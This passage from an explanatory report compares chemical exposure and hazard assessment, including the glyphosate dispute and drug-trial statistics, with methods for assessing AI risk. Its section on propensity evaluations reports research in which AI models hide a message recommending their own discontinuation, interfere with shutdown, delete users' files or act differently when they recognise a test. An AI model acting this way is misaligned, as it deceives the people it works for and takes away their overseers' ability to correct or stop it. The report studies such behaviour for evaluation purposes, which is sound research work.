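C is the concentration, IR the intake rate and BW the body weight. EF is the days of exposure per year, ED is the years of exposure, and AT is the number of days over which the assessor averages the dose. If an adult drinks the well water only at work, 250 days a year for ten years, the average dose over those ten years is about 0.001 mg/kg/day. For cancer, the EPA averages the dose over a whole lifetime, so if that lifetime is 70 years, the same person's average dose falls to about 0.00014 mg/kg/day.

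The same intake can therefore give results that differ sevenfold, depending on the averaging time. Averaging can also hide short periods of heavy exposure, since one year of badly contaminated water can give the same lifetime average as 70 years of slightly contaminated water. The EPA says it is moving from average daily doses to methods that add up a person's exposure from several sources, or to several chemicals, at each stage of life. For the family with the well, this would mean adding the solvent they breathe in the shower to the solvent they drink.

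### Measuring the environment and the body

The concentration in the formula usually comes from ambient monitoring, which measures the chemical in shared air, water or soil. One instrument can cover a whole neighbourhood cheaply. But air pollution can vary from block to block with the traffic, as Vandenberg, Rayasam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*. It can also vary with height, so a child may breathe different air from the adult walking alongside.

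In scenario evaluation, the assessor combines a chemical's concentration with assumptions about how people behave, such as how much fish they eat. The EPA publishes handbooks of typical figures for these assumptions. EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Approaches* classifies the method as indirect because nobody measures the dose itself.

In personal monitoring, people wear a sensor as they go about their day. Employers have long used such sensors to measure workers' exposure to noise and radiation. A sensor measures the air around its wearer more accurately than a distant monitoring station does, but it misses exposure through food, and the wearer can take it off. Putting sensors on enough people to represent a population is also expensive.

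Biomonitoring measures a chemical, or the substances the body turns it into, in blood or urine. It captures exposure by every route, so it can reveal unsuspected sources when people excrete more of a chemical than the known sources could supply. To estimate a daily dose from a urine sample, toxicologists need a model of how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes the chemical.

Before 2012, according to Vandenberg and colleagues, scientists assumed that phthalates, chemicals used in plastics, could enter through the skin only if a person touched something containing them. Researchers then had volunteers sit for six hours in a chamber with phthalates in the air while breathing clean air from a separate supply. The phthalates in their urine still rose, which suggests that skin can absorb them from the air.

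Biomonitoring can also miss widespread exposure. American researchers found a breakdown product of the weedkiller atrazine in the urine of fewer than 5% of people tested, which was surprising given how much atrazine farmers used. The body converts atrazine into several other substances, and the test had looked for only one of them.

Blood tests also come too late to prevent the exposure they detect, but they are useful for checking whether a clean-up worked. Near the Bunker Hill lead smelter in Idaho, more than 75% of children had over 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the 1970s. Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, a clean-up reduced the share of children with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre from over 40% to under 5%.

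### Predicting exposure to unmeasured chemicals

Few chemicals have any monitoring data, so assessors often rely on computer models. Arnot, Brown and colleagues used one to estimate human exposure to 12,619 organic chemicals in *Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment* (2012). Their model represents a region of 100,000 square kilometres with air, water, soil, farms and wildlife. For each chemical, it calculates how much goes into each part, how fast it breaks down, and how much builds up in the animals and plants that people eat.

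The estimated daily intakes covered about 15 orders of magnitude, so the largest was roughly a million billion times the smallest. When Arnot and colleagues instead calculated the fraction of each chemical's emissions that people would take in, the range shrank to about seven orders of magnitude. Much of the difference in intake between chemicals therefore comes from the amounts industry releases.

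The amount released was also the least certain number in the model. For a typical chemical, Arnot and colleagues allowed for the true figure to be up to 500 times higher or lower than their estimate. Doubling the emissions doubles the predicted intake, so any error in the emissions estimate causes a proportional error in the result. The model is therefore better for deciding which chemicals to measure first than for deciding whether a particular exposure is safe.

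It also leaves out direct contact with consumer products, a large source of exposure to many chemicals. To help fill this gap, EPA scientists built a database of more than 75,000 chemicals and 15,000 products, which Dionisio, Phillips and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Chemical and Products Database*. Manufacturers often list ingredients without the amounts. But American law requires makers of personal care products to list ingredients from the largest share to the smallest, so the researchers could use the order to estimate a likely range for each ingredient's share. Ingredient lists still do not show how often people use a product.

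### Groups that averages hide

Suppose 95 people in a village take in 0.001 mg/kg/day of a chemical and the other five, who eat fish from a polluted lake, take in 0.2. The average is about 0.011, or 11% of a reference dose of 0.1, but those five people are getting twice the reference dose.

The EPA's handbooks address part of this problem by giving two intake rates. The per capita rate averages over everyone in a survey, including people who never eat the food, while the consumer-only rate leaves those people out. If one person in ten eats 100 grams of lake fish a day and the rest eat none, the per capita rate is 10 grams and the consumer-only rate is 100. An assessor needs the per capita rate to estimate the population's total intake and the consumer-only rate to estimate how much fish eaters consume.

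People can also be at greater risk because the same dose affects them more. A 2016 revision of the main American law on industrial chemicals requires the EPA to consider both people with greater exposure and people with greater susceptibility. Children may belong to both groups, because they put their hands in their mouths and their brains are still developing. Models of how the body handles chemicals predict these differences poorly, because researchers usually build them from data on young, healthy adults, often men.

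Regulators sometimes replace the average with a high percentile, such as the exposure that 95% or 99.9% of people stay below. Vandenberg and colleagues object that even the 99.9th percentile, which the EPA uses for pesticides, leaves tens of thousands of Americans exposed to potentially concerning levels. If everyone in a population of about 340 million were exposed, the number of people above that percentile would be higher, about 340,000.

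### What critics say about exposure assessment

Vandenberg and colleagues argue that exposure assessments tend to underestimate how much people take in, partly because assessors make unrealistic assumptions about behaviour. When the European Food Safety Authority estimated how much bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some till receipts, passes through the skin, it assumed that people typically handle one receipt a day for ten seconds with three fingertips. Researchers who watched people in a cafeteria found that customers held their receipts for 11.6 minutes on average, and most touched them with their palms as well. About 2% used their receipts in unusual ways, such as blotting lipstick with them or putting them in their mouths.

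Customers in the cafeteria study, which Vandenberg helped conduct, had to hold their receipts while they waited for their food. People who put a receipt straight into a bag would have much less contact. The study shows that ten seconds is too short for some people, but it doesn't provide a better average for everyone.

Assessments also go out of date. Regulators once assumed that farmers sprayed the weedkiller glyphosate only before crops came up, so little would remain in food. Some farmers later began spraying it on wheat and oats shortly before harvest to dry them. The chemical and its toxicity test results had not changed, but people were now exposed to it through a pathway the old assessment had left out.

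A manufacturer's test can miss exposure because its conditions differ from ordinary use. To test Firemaster 550, a flame retardant for furniture foam, its maker laid wet filters on cloth-covered blocks of foam for eight days. The company detected no chemicals in the filters and concluded that people would not be exposed. But sitting on furniture squeezes chemicals out of the foam into the air and dust. Researchers later found components of the product in house dust and wildlife around the world.

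Confidentiality and divided regulation also make exposure harder to measure. Companies have kept the identities of more than 10,000 chemicals in the EPA's inventory confidential. Agencies often assess only the sources they regulate, so the EPA may ignore cosmetics and the FDA may ignore other consumer products, even though both contribute to the same person's dose.

Vandenberg and colleagues want regulators to apply extra adjustment factors where exposure data is missing. Each of their cases is convincing, but they selected the cases to illustrate underestimates, so the cases do not show how often assessments underestimate exposure. The default assumption of 2 litres from a single well errs toward overestimating it. Fotouhi criticised the EPA's toxicity values for accumulated caution, and adding exposure factors to those already in the reference dose would invite the same criticism.

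Exposure assessment has no standard procedure. In *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States*, Nembhard, Boles and colleagues (2026) examined 99 American approaches and found only five that met their criteria for a complete and general method. Some approaches began by defining the population and others by collecting data. Nembhard and colleagues, who work at an exposure and risk sciences firm, combined the five into one procedure, in which the first step is to establish what the assessment is for.

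### Exposure to AI systems

An exposure assessor studying an AI system would want to know who has access to it, which tools and safeguards come with it, how often people use it and for what. A student who asks a chatbot to check an essay once a month and a teenager who confides in one for three hours a day are both users, but their exposure differs as much as that of someone who visits a city and someone who has breathed its air for decades.

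*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure is the effect on a person, whether or not they choose it, of AI that other people and institutions use. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked their case as less urgent.

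Parikh and colleagues divide personal exposure into access, tools used, intensity, purpose and dependency. They also want researchers to record the conditions that institutions set, including the law, the company's safety filters and how often it updates the model. Two chatbots that look identical may expose people to very different content because one has weaker filters.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the pollution comparison has limits. AI can help people as well as harm them, and it may be beneficial in moderation but harmful in extreme use. Ambient and personal exposure are also hard to separate, because someone who scrolls through health videos chooses to watch them but doesn't choose the software that selects them.

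"Exposure to AI" is also about as broad a category as "exposure to chemicals". Almost everyone in a rich country probably has some ambient exposure, so the total is a poor guide to anybody's risk. An assessor would do better to pick one harm and define exposure for that harm. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers to health questions contain a dangerous error. A person who asks two such questions a week gets about one dangerous answer a year, while someone who asks ten a day gets about 37. This calculation has the same form as the one for well water, with the error rate as the concentration and the number of questions as the intake. It has no neat equivalent of body weight, although a nurse would probably recognise more of the errors than a frightened patient would.

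### Surveys and company logs

Parikh and colleagues illustrate their approach with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, which NORC at the University of Chicago conducted for the Brookings Institution. It found that 57% used generative AI, which produces text or images, for at least one personal purpose. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way. The survey is at least nine months old, so the figure may well be higher now.

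AI use differed widely between groups. About 20% of college-educated adults used AI every day, compared with 8% of those without a college education. Among adults who had not finished high school, 73% rarely or never used it. Use for health followed a different pattern. Among Black adults, 30% reported it, compared with 16% of White adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. Parikh and colleagues suggest that Black adults may have more health problems and less affordable care, but they can't test this explanation with the survey. They also warn that the samples for individual groups are small.

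A survey like this can count people who do not use AI, but it is a poor measure of how much everyone else uses it. People are bad at estimating how much time they spend online, and the 57% includes everyone from occasional users to people who rely on a chatbot every day. Parikh and colleagues propose checking people's answers against records their phones collect automatically.

AI companies have much better records of how much people use their products. Their logs can show how many messages people send, when, and about what, without relying on anybody's memory. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of this data, using software to sort conversations by topic or task.

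A company's logs cover only people who use its product. Parikh and colleagues compare using logs to study AI's effects on health to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In the EPA's terms, a company can calculate a consumer-only rate from its logs but needs a survey to get a per capita rate. Without a comparison group of non-users, it also can't tell whether its heavy users are lonelier than other people, let alone whether the product made them lonelier.

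A company's logs are incomplete even for its own users. Someone who divides their time among three chatbots looks like a light user to each company, much as the EPA and FDA can each see only part of a person's exposure to a chemical. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer may have no record of their use. A conversation log also does not show whether the user followed the chatbot's advice, or how that advice affected a relative or patient who never saw it.

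Counting only conversations can also mislead. If 2% of conversations are about suicide, a few people could be talking about it constantly, or many people could have mentioned it once, and these situations call for very different responses. A company that wants its figures to be useful for exposure assessment should therefore report the number of people as well as the number of conversations, and show how use is distributed among those people. The average number of messages per user would not reveal the heaviest users, just as the village average did not reveal the people who ate the fish.

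Ambient exposure needs different records, because the hospital or insurer that uses the software decides whom it affects. Parikh and colleagues call for registries of AI exposure, independent audits and laws that require companies to share data while protecting privacy. They note that governments already require reporting that gives researchers independent access to data on pollution and medicines, whereas AI companies control most of the data needed to study their products. Until that changes, outsiders will have to estimate how much AI is used from surveys, as Arnot and colleagues had to guess at emissions.

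### A risk model from climate science

Some researchers have looked to climate science for a model of AI risk. They start from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk levels largely by area of use. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk, whether a small shop uses it once a year or a national employer uses it every day. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's recent guidelines include a specific method for calculating risk.

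Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose adapting the risk model used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The model treats risk as the result of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A flood is a hazard, the houses on the flood plain are exposed to it, weak foundations make them vulnerable, and a flood barrier is a response.

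*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Part of the model | Example from Ferrigno and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in toxicology |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Opaque software and poor or misused training data | Hazard |
| Exposure | Legal principles at stake, such as equality and the right to a defence | What the chemical could damage, such as the liver |
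| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, economic conditions and education | Susceptibility |
| Response | Rules and other measures that counter the hazard | Risk management |

In toxicology, "exposure" means an amount of contact, while in the climate model it means whatever could be harmed. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) use a similar model from research on natural disasters, in which the exposure to a volcano includes the number of people and buildings an eruption would affect. This meaning is closer to the toxicological one because it includes a count. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minor hazard can create a high risk if enough people are exposed, and they give age limits on social networks as an example of reducing exposure.

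One clear advantage of the climate model over the daily-dose formula is that it treats vulnerability separately. Toxicologists mostly account for vulnerability by building the same tenfold factor into the reference dose for every group. An assessor who has to list the vulnerable groups is more likely to notice that defendants with little money will find it harder to challenge a score.

But the model makes it easy to forget how much the system is used. In the version by Ferrigno and colleagues, the likelihood of harm depends on the hazards and the measures against them, and the example doesn't include the number of defendants the software assesses. Novelli and colleagues describe their method as semi-quantitative, but its numbers come from weighing legal values against each other. A court that adopted the model would still need to count the defendants who receive scores and find out how often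 judges follow the scores.

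## Acting on hazard alone or on risk

Measuring exposure is slow and expensive, and some laws do not require it. These hazard-based rules require action as soon as someone shows that an agent can cause harm. Under a risk-based rule, the regulator must first find out how much of the agent people are exposed to and how that compares with the amount that does harm. American food law contains both kinds of rule.

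### The Delaney Clause and the residue limit

Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law in 1958. The clause forbids the FDA to approve any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", whatever the dose. If an additive gives rats cancer at a thousand times the amount people eat, the FDA has to refuse it, even if its own scientists think the risk to people is close to zero.

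The FDA applied a matching clause for colourings in January 2025, when it withdrew approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets. Male rats had developed cancer after eating large amounts of it. The agency said that a hormonal mechanism specific to rats caused the cancer and that people typically eat far less of the dye, but the law did not allow it to consider either point.

A limit on pesticide residues takes exposure into account. *Glyphosate*, a 2015 explainer from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), defines a maximum residue level as the highest concentration the law permits in food when farmers apply a pesticide correctly. To check that the limit is safe, a regulator compares the amount of residue people would eat with the acceptable daily intake, the European counterpart of a reference dose. For the weedkiller glyphosate, EFSA set that intake at 0.5 mg/kg/day, or 35 mg a day for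 a 70 kg adult. If flour contained 5 mg of glyphosate per kilogram, the adult would have to eat 7 kg of flour a day to reach the acceptable daily intake. The regulator would also count the residues in everything else the person eats.

The American test is similar. By statute, the EPA may set a residue limit only if it finds a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" (quoted in The National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026).

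Until 1996 the Delaney Clause also covered pesticide residues that became more concentrated during food processing. The EPA could therefore allow a pesticide on fresh tomatoes but have to forbid it in tomato paste. Congress then moved all pesticide residues to the risk-based test but left additives and colourings under the clause.

### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

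People often explain the disagreement by saying that IARC judged the hazard and EFSA judged the risk. Both could then be right, because a substance may be able to cause cancer and still cause none at the doses people receive. IARC does assess only hazard, and in 2016 a joint meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did separate the two questions. It could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but it judged a cancer risk from food unlikely.

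EFSA, however, rejected the cancer hazard as well as the risk. It proposed no cancer classification for glyphosate under the EU's labelling law, which classifies chemicals by the harm they can cause, regardless of exposure. All but one of the member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer. The European Chemicals Agency, which also classifies chemicals by hazard, later reached the same conclusion, and IARC responded that this did not affect its own evaluation. IARC is not always stricter than the EU. Of 53 pesticides that both had classified by then, about half had equivalent classifications, and the EU was stricter somewhat more often than it was milder.

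The two agencies answered the same question differently partly because they admitted different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence. Companies had carried out most of the long-term animal tests of glyphosate for regulators, so IARC had to rely on the regulators' published summaries, some more than a decade old. EFSA had the companies' full reports, including five valid studies that IARC did not consider, two in mice and three in rats, but outside scientists could not check all of EFSA's data. Several members of IARC's panel later objected that some of the unpublished studies also showed tumours increasing with dose. If they are right, the extra studies do not explain much of the disagreement.

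IARC and EFSA also classified different things. IARC considered glyphosate together with the weedkillers that contain it, while EFSA considered glyphosate alone and left the products to national authorities. The products contain other chemicals, such as one that helps glyphosate penetrate leaves. Some products damaged DNA in tests where pure glyphosate did not, and EFSA suspects that the added chemicals caused the damage. EFSA considers the distinction between glyphosate and its products the main reason the agencies weighed the evidence differently.

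That may be true of the DNA tests, but it cannot explain the argument over tumours in animals. Both agencies had rejected the animal cancer studies of finished products as inadequate, so the tumours they disagreed about came from tests of glyphosate itself.

### Reading the tumour counts

IARC found that kidney tumours in one study of male mice, and a tumour of the blood vessels in another, became more common as the dose rose. No single dosed group in either study differed significantly from the untreated mice, and EFSA's reviewers treated both results as insignificant.

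Suppose, for example, that an experimenter divides 200 mice into four groups of 50, and tumours appear in 0, 0, 1 and 4 animals as the dose rises from zero. If the experimenter compares only the highest-dose group with the untreated group, chance alone would put all four tumours in the dosed group about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard for significance. A trend test, which looks for a steady rise across all four groups, gives a significant result, because chance would produce a rise at least this steep only about 0.5% of the time.

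IARC's panel members argued that trend tests suit rare tumours better because they use more of the data. EFSA's reviewers looked for other signs that a trend was real, checking whether similar studies had found it and whether the number of tumours was unusual compared with untreated mice in past experiments. They also distrusted effects that appeared only at very high doses, which they thought might result from general poisoning. The panel members replied that the mice at those doses showed no serious poisoning.

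EFSA's caution about chance is reasonable, because a researcher who tests 20 unrelated types of tumour, each at the 5% level, should expect about one false positive. But each of EFSA's checks also makes it easier to dismiss a real effect.

The human evidence was also open to interpretation. Some researchers asked people with and without non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, about their past pesticide use. The patients reported more use, but ill people may search their memories harder. Another team followed farmers and other pesticide users over time and found that the lymphoma rate was only 1.1 times as high among those who used glyphosate as among those who did not. EFSA gave this second design more weight. But with 92 cases, the plausible range for this ratio was 0.7 to 1.9, so the result was compatible with both no effect and a near doubling of the rate. Half the participants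 had been in the study for less than seven years, which may be too short for a cancer to develop.

The Red Book committee called choices like these risk assessment policy. IARC was more willing than EFSA to risk a false alarm and less willing to risk missing a weak effect.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

At a symposium in Seattle in March 2026, scientists who consider glyphosate dangerous said that newer research had strengthened the case for IARC's classification, according to The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* (2026). One of them, Christopher Portier, took part in the 2015 IARC review and has advised a law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits. Environmental Health News' *Common pesticide causes multiple malignant tumors in rats* describes a new experiment that found several kinds of tumour in both sexes, many of them normally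 very rare in rats.

In November 2026, researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a US government institute, released three reviews before peer review. According to the advocacy group Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of cancer in animals and some inconsistent evidence in people. The group also says the findings "mirrored" IARC's classification. This overstates the findings, because NIEHS's *Protocol Development* says the team dropped the steps needed to reach a formal conclusion about the strength of the evidence.

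Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, replied that the reviews contain no new data and offer little support for a link with cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity agrees that there is no new data, and says the reviewers differed from the EPA mainly in how they weighed the existing studies.

The EPA's position on glyphosate is unsettled. It found no risks of concern in 2017. Food Safety Magazine reports that a federal appeals court overturned the agency's safety decision in 2022, partly because the agency had not adequately considered the risk to people. The EPA then withdrew the decision. In August the EPA (2026) said it would finish a new health assessment in late 2026. A month later Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported that the agency expected to finish in early 2027.

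The new assessment will cover finished weedkillers, exposure at work and residues from spraying just before harvest, according to The National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). It should therefore be more relevant to farm workers than a review of glyphosate alone. The politics are awkward because President Trump's administration has issued an order declaring glyphosate production important to national security (Interia, *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*), while his health secretary has spent years arguing that the chemical is dangerous.

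In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA has approved the label without one, according to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The ruling overturned a $1.25 million award to John Durnell, who developed lymphoma after years of using Roundup. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that Durnell was asking for nothing beyond what federal law already required, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court scales back Roundup cancer suits in win for Bayer*. The Court treated the EPA's finding as decisive for the label and did not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer.

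In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement that requires Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, to pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* reports that the company still denies that Roundup causes cancer and that opponents could appeal. In Europe, PAN Europe and other environmental groups have asked the EU's General Court to overturn glyphosate's latest approval.

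### The case for each rule

The main advantage of a hazard-based rule is that it doesn't go out of date when people's habits change. When farmers started spraying glyphosate just before harvest, exposure estimates needed revising, but a finding that glyphosate can cause cancer would still have been valid. Hazard also takes less work to establish, since one set of animal tests covers every use of a chemical, while an assessor has to estimate exposure separately for each use.

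But a hazard classification doesn't show how much harm to expect. IARC's classes reflect the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, so its highest class contains both tobacco smoking and processed meat. According to figures the World Health Organization published in 2015, smoking causes about a million cancer deaths a year and diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000. A regulator who treated the two alike would badly misjudge where to spend money.

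Glyphosate's "probably carcinogenic" label is likewise the same for someone who eats bread and someone who sprays fields for a living, although NIEHS says the highest exposures occur at work. If glyphosate does cause cancer, gloves and protective clothing for workers might prevent more cases than a stricter limit on glyphosate in bread, but finding out requires an exposure assessment.

Hazard-based rules can also favour chemicals that nobody has tested. A manufacturer can satisfy such a rule by replacing a proven carcinogen with a substance that has no cancer data, which may leave its customers worse off.

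A hazard-based rule therefore makes most sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible and the regulator cannot control exposure later. Otherwise, a hazard finding is better used as a reason to measure exposure than as the basis for a final decision.

### Capability thresholds in AI

AI companies' safety frameworks start from hazard. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and sets a level of each, called a capability threshold, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The safeguards apply even if no one has yet misused the model. Unlike the Delaney Clause, a threshold usually leads to restrictions on a product rather than a ban.

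Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new ways. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). In September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking (*Path to Astra*). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers but kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

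Anthropic reported a more mixed finding in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A model can be a serious hazard and still fall below a particular threshold. The judgment therefore depends heavily on where the company sets the threshold, just as the limit in the EPA's rat study depended on whether a rise in liver enzymes counted as harm.

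OpenAI's precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex also reversed the usual burden of proof. IARC needs evidence that a chemical causes cancer before listing it, while a company acting as a precaution assumes that a model has a dangerous ability until it can rule that out. This is sensible because capability tests can easily miss an ability.

The weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the rule, runs the test and can change the consequences. Only Congress can repeal the Delaney Clause, but Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

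### Testing before and after safeguards

Companies can test a model before or after they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or installing filters that block its answers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should report both results, because either one alone can mislead.

Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 2% with them. The 60% is the better measure of hazard, because it is roughly what someone could get by stealing the model and removing its safeguards, or by finding a reliable way around them. The 2% is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Readers need both figures to tell a weak model from a strong one that usually refuses, and to tell whether the safeguards work.

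EFSA's critics raised a similar problem when they objected to judging a weedkiller by its active ingredient. In both cases, the product people use differs from what the assessor tested. The chemicals added to a weedkiller may make it more toxic, while an AI company adds safeguards to make its model safer. Measuring either effect requires testing the product with and without the additions.

The second test also needs people who try to defeat the safeguards. A model that refuses 98% of plainly worded requests may refuse far fewer once someone learns how to disguise them. That drop may matter more to a company deciding whether to release the model than the gap between 60% and 2%.

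### Counting only added risk

A model that gives dangerous advice may not make anyone more dangerous if the same advice is easy to find elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that assessors should count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as web search. They found that much of the research on misuse of models that anyone can download had not made this comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same idea in their uplift ratio.

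The argument is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if would-be attackers can get equivalent help from a library. But the estimated increase in risk depends on which tools count as already available. If each company compares its new model with the best models on the market, it will nearly always find that the increase is small.

Suppose 1% of amateurs can carry out some attack using only web search, and each new model raises the success rate by a fifth relative to the previous model. After ten models, the rate is about 6.2%. Every company could truthfully report that its own model had added little, and no single release would have stood out as the one to stop.

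The American law on pesticide residues avoids this problem by requiring the EPA to consider aggregate exposure. A manufacturer cannot get a new use approved just by showing that it adds little to what people already eat, because the total still has to be safe. AI companies could do something similar by comparing each new model both with its current rivals and with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine and no AI. The comparison with the baseline would show how far the total risk had risen, and the comparison with rivals would show how much of that rise one company could prevent by holding its model back.

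## Estimating rates of harm before release

A company that has compared its new model with a fixed baseline still has to predict how often the model will do harm once people use it. Drug developers face the same problem before a regulator approves a medicine. During a trial, they count adverse events, meaning any medical problems patients have, whether or not the drug caused them. They compare the rate among patients who took the drug with the rate among those who did not.

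### Propensity as an event rate

If 40 of 2,000 patients who take a drug for six months develop a rash, the adverse-event rate is 2% for that dose, length of treatment and kind of patient. Similarly, if a model in a propensity evaluation deletes files the user wanted to keep in 40 of 2,000 test runs, the rate is 2% for those instructions, tools and tasks. A capability test may need only one success, but a drug trial or propensity evaluation also has to count the uneventful cases to calculate a rate.

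Some researchers object to reading propensity this way. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would act against people's wishes. The first versions of their tests typically produced no cases, so they had to change the scenarios until the behaviour appeared. A rate from such a scenario partly reflects how hard the tester worked to produce the behaviour. A drug trial would have a similar problem if it enrolled only patients who had reacted badly to similar drugs.

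Testers also can't determine the cause of a behaviour from a high rate alone. A model that often interferes when people try to shut it down may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a tester could get almost any behaviour from it with the right scenario.

Järviniemi and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore measured how the rate of harmful behaviour changed when they altered one feature of a scenario. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 features across 11 scenarios, including whether the model faced replacement, whether people would review its actions, and the date. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in total. Features that would matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such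 as a threat of replacement, explained about as much of the behaviour as features that would not, such as the wording of instructions about how to reason.

This approach is better for finding causes, and drug trials use a placebo group for a similar reason. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the absolute rate. Doubling a rate of 1 in 10 adds 100,000 cases in a million uses, while doubling a rate of 1 in a million adds one.

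Another objection is that trial patients are at least a sample of people with the disease, whereas testers usually invent their scenarios or pick difficult ones. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that error rates on its hardest test conversations do not represent average use. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing scenarios from real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do, and this difference is harder to remove.

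### What each trial phase can detect

The number of people who take a drug in a trial limits how rare a harm the trial can find. The table uses round numbers for the three phases.

| Phase | People who take the drug | Harm with about a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A phase 1 trial can find harms that are common and appear quickly. Giving TGN1412 to six men was enough to reveal its danger. But if a drug harms one person in 100, a trial with 30 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

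Doctors who see a case may also not know whether the drug caused it. They may quickly suspect the drug if a healthy young volunteer's liver fails, but they have much less reason to suspect it when a 65-year-old has a heart attack, since many people of that age have one anyway. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks.

To find out whether a drug causes a common illness, researchers have to compare treated and untreated patients. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises this to 2%. By the usual formula, the researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises the rate only to 1.1%, they need about 163,000 in each group. That increase would still cause 1,000 extra heart attacks among a million users.

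### The rule of three

When a trial finds no cases of some harm, researchers can still calculate how common the harm might be. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the 3% upper limit mentioned earlier for the success rate of a model that fails all 100 attempts at a task. The limit is the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, and the true rate may be much lower or zero.

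If 3,000 patients in a trial take a drug and none suffers a given harm, the upper bound on the rate of that harm is about 1 in 1,000. The trial cannot exclude lower rates. If half of the 3,000 patients receive a placebo instead, only 1,500 take the drug and the bound rises to about 1 in 500.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 patients would have no cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74. Among a million users, the same drug would cause about 100 cases.

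The developer would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case might be a coincidence, and the developer would need about 63,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least three. Few companies could afford trials of that size for every drug, and patients would wait longer for treatments that work.

### Patients and harms that trials miss

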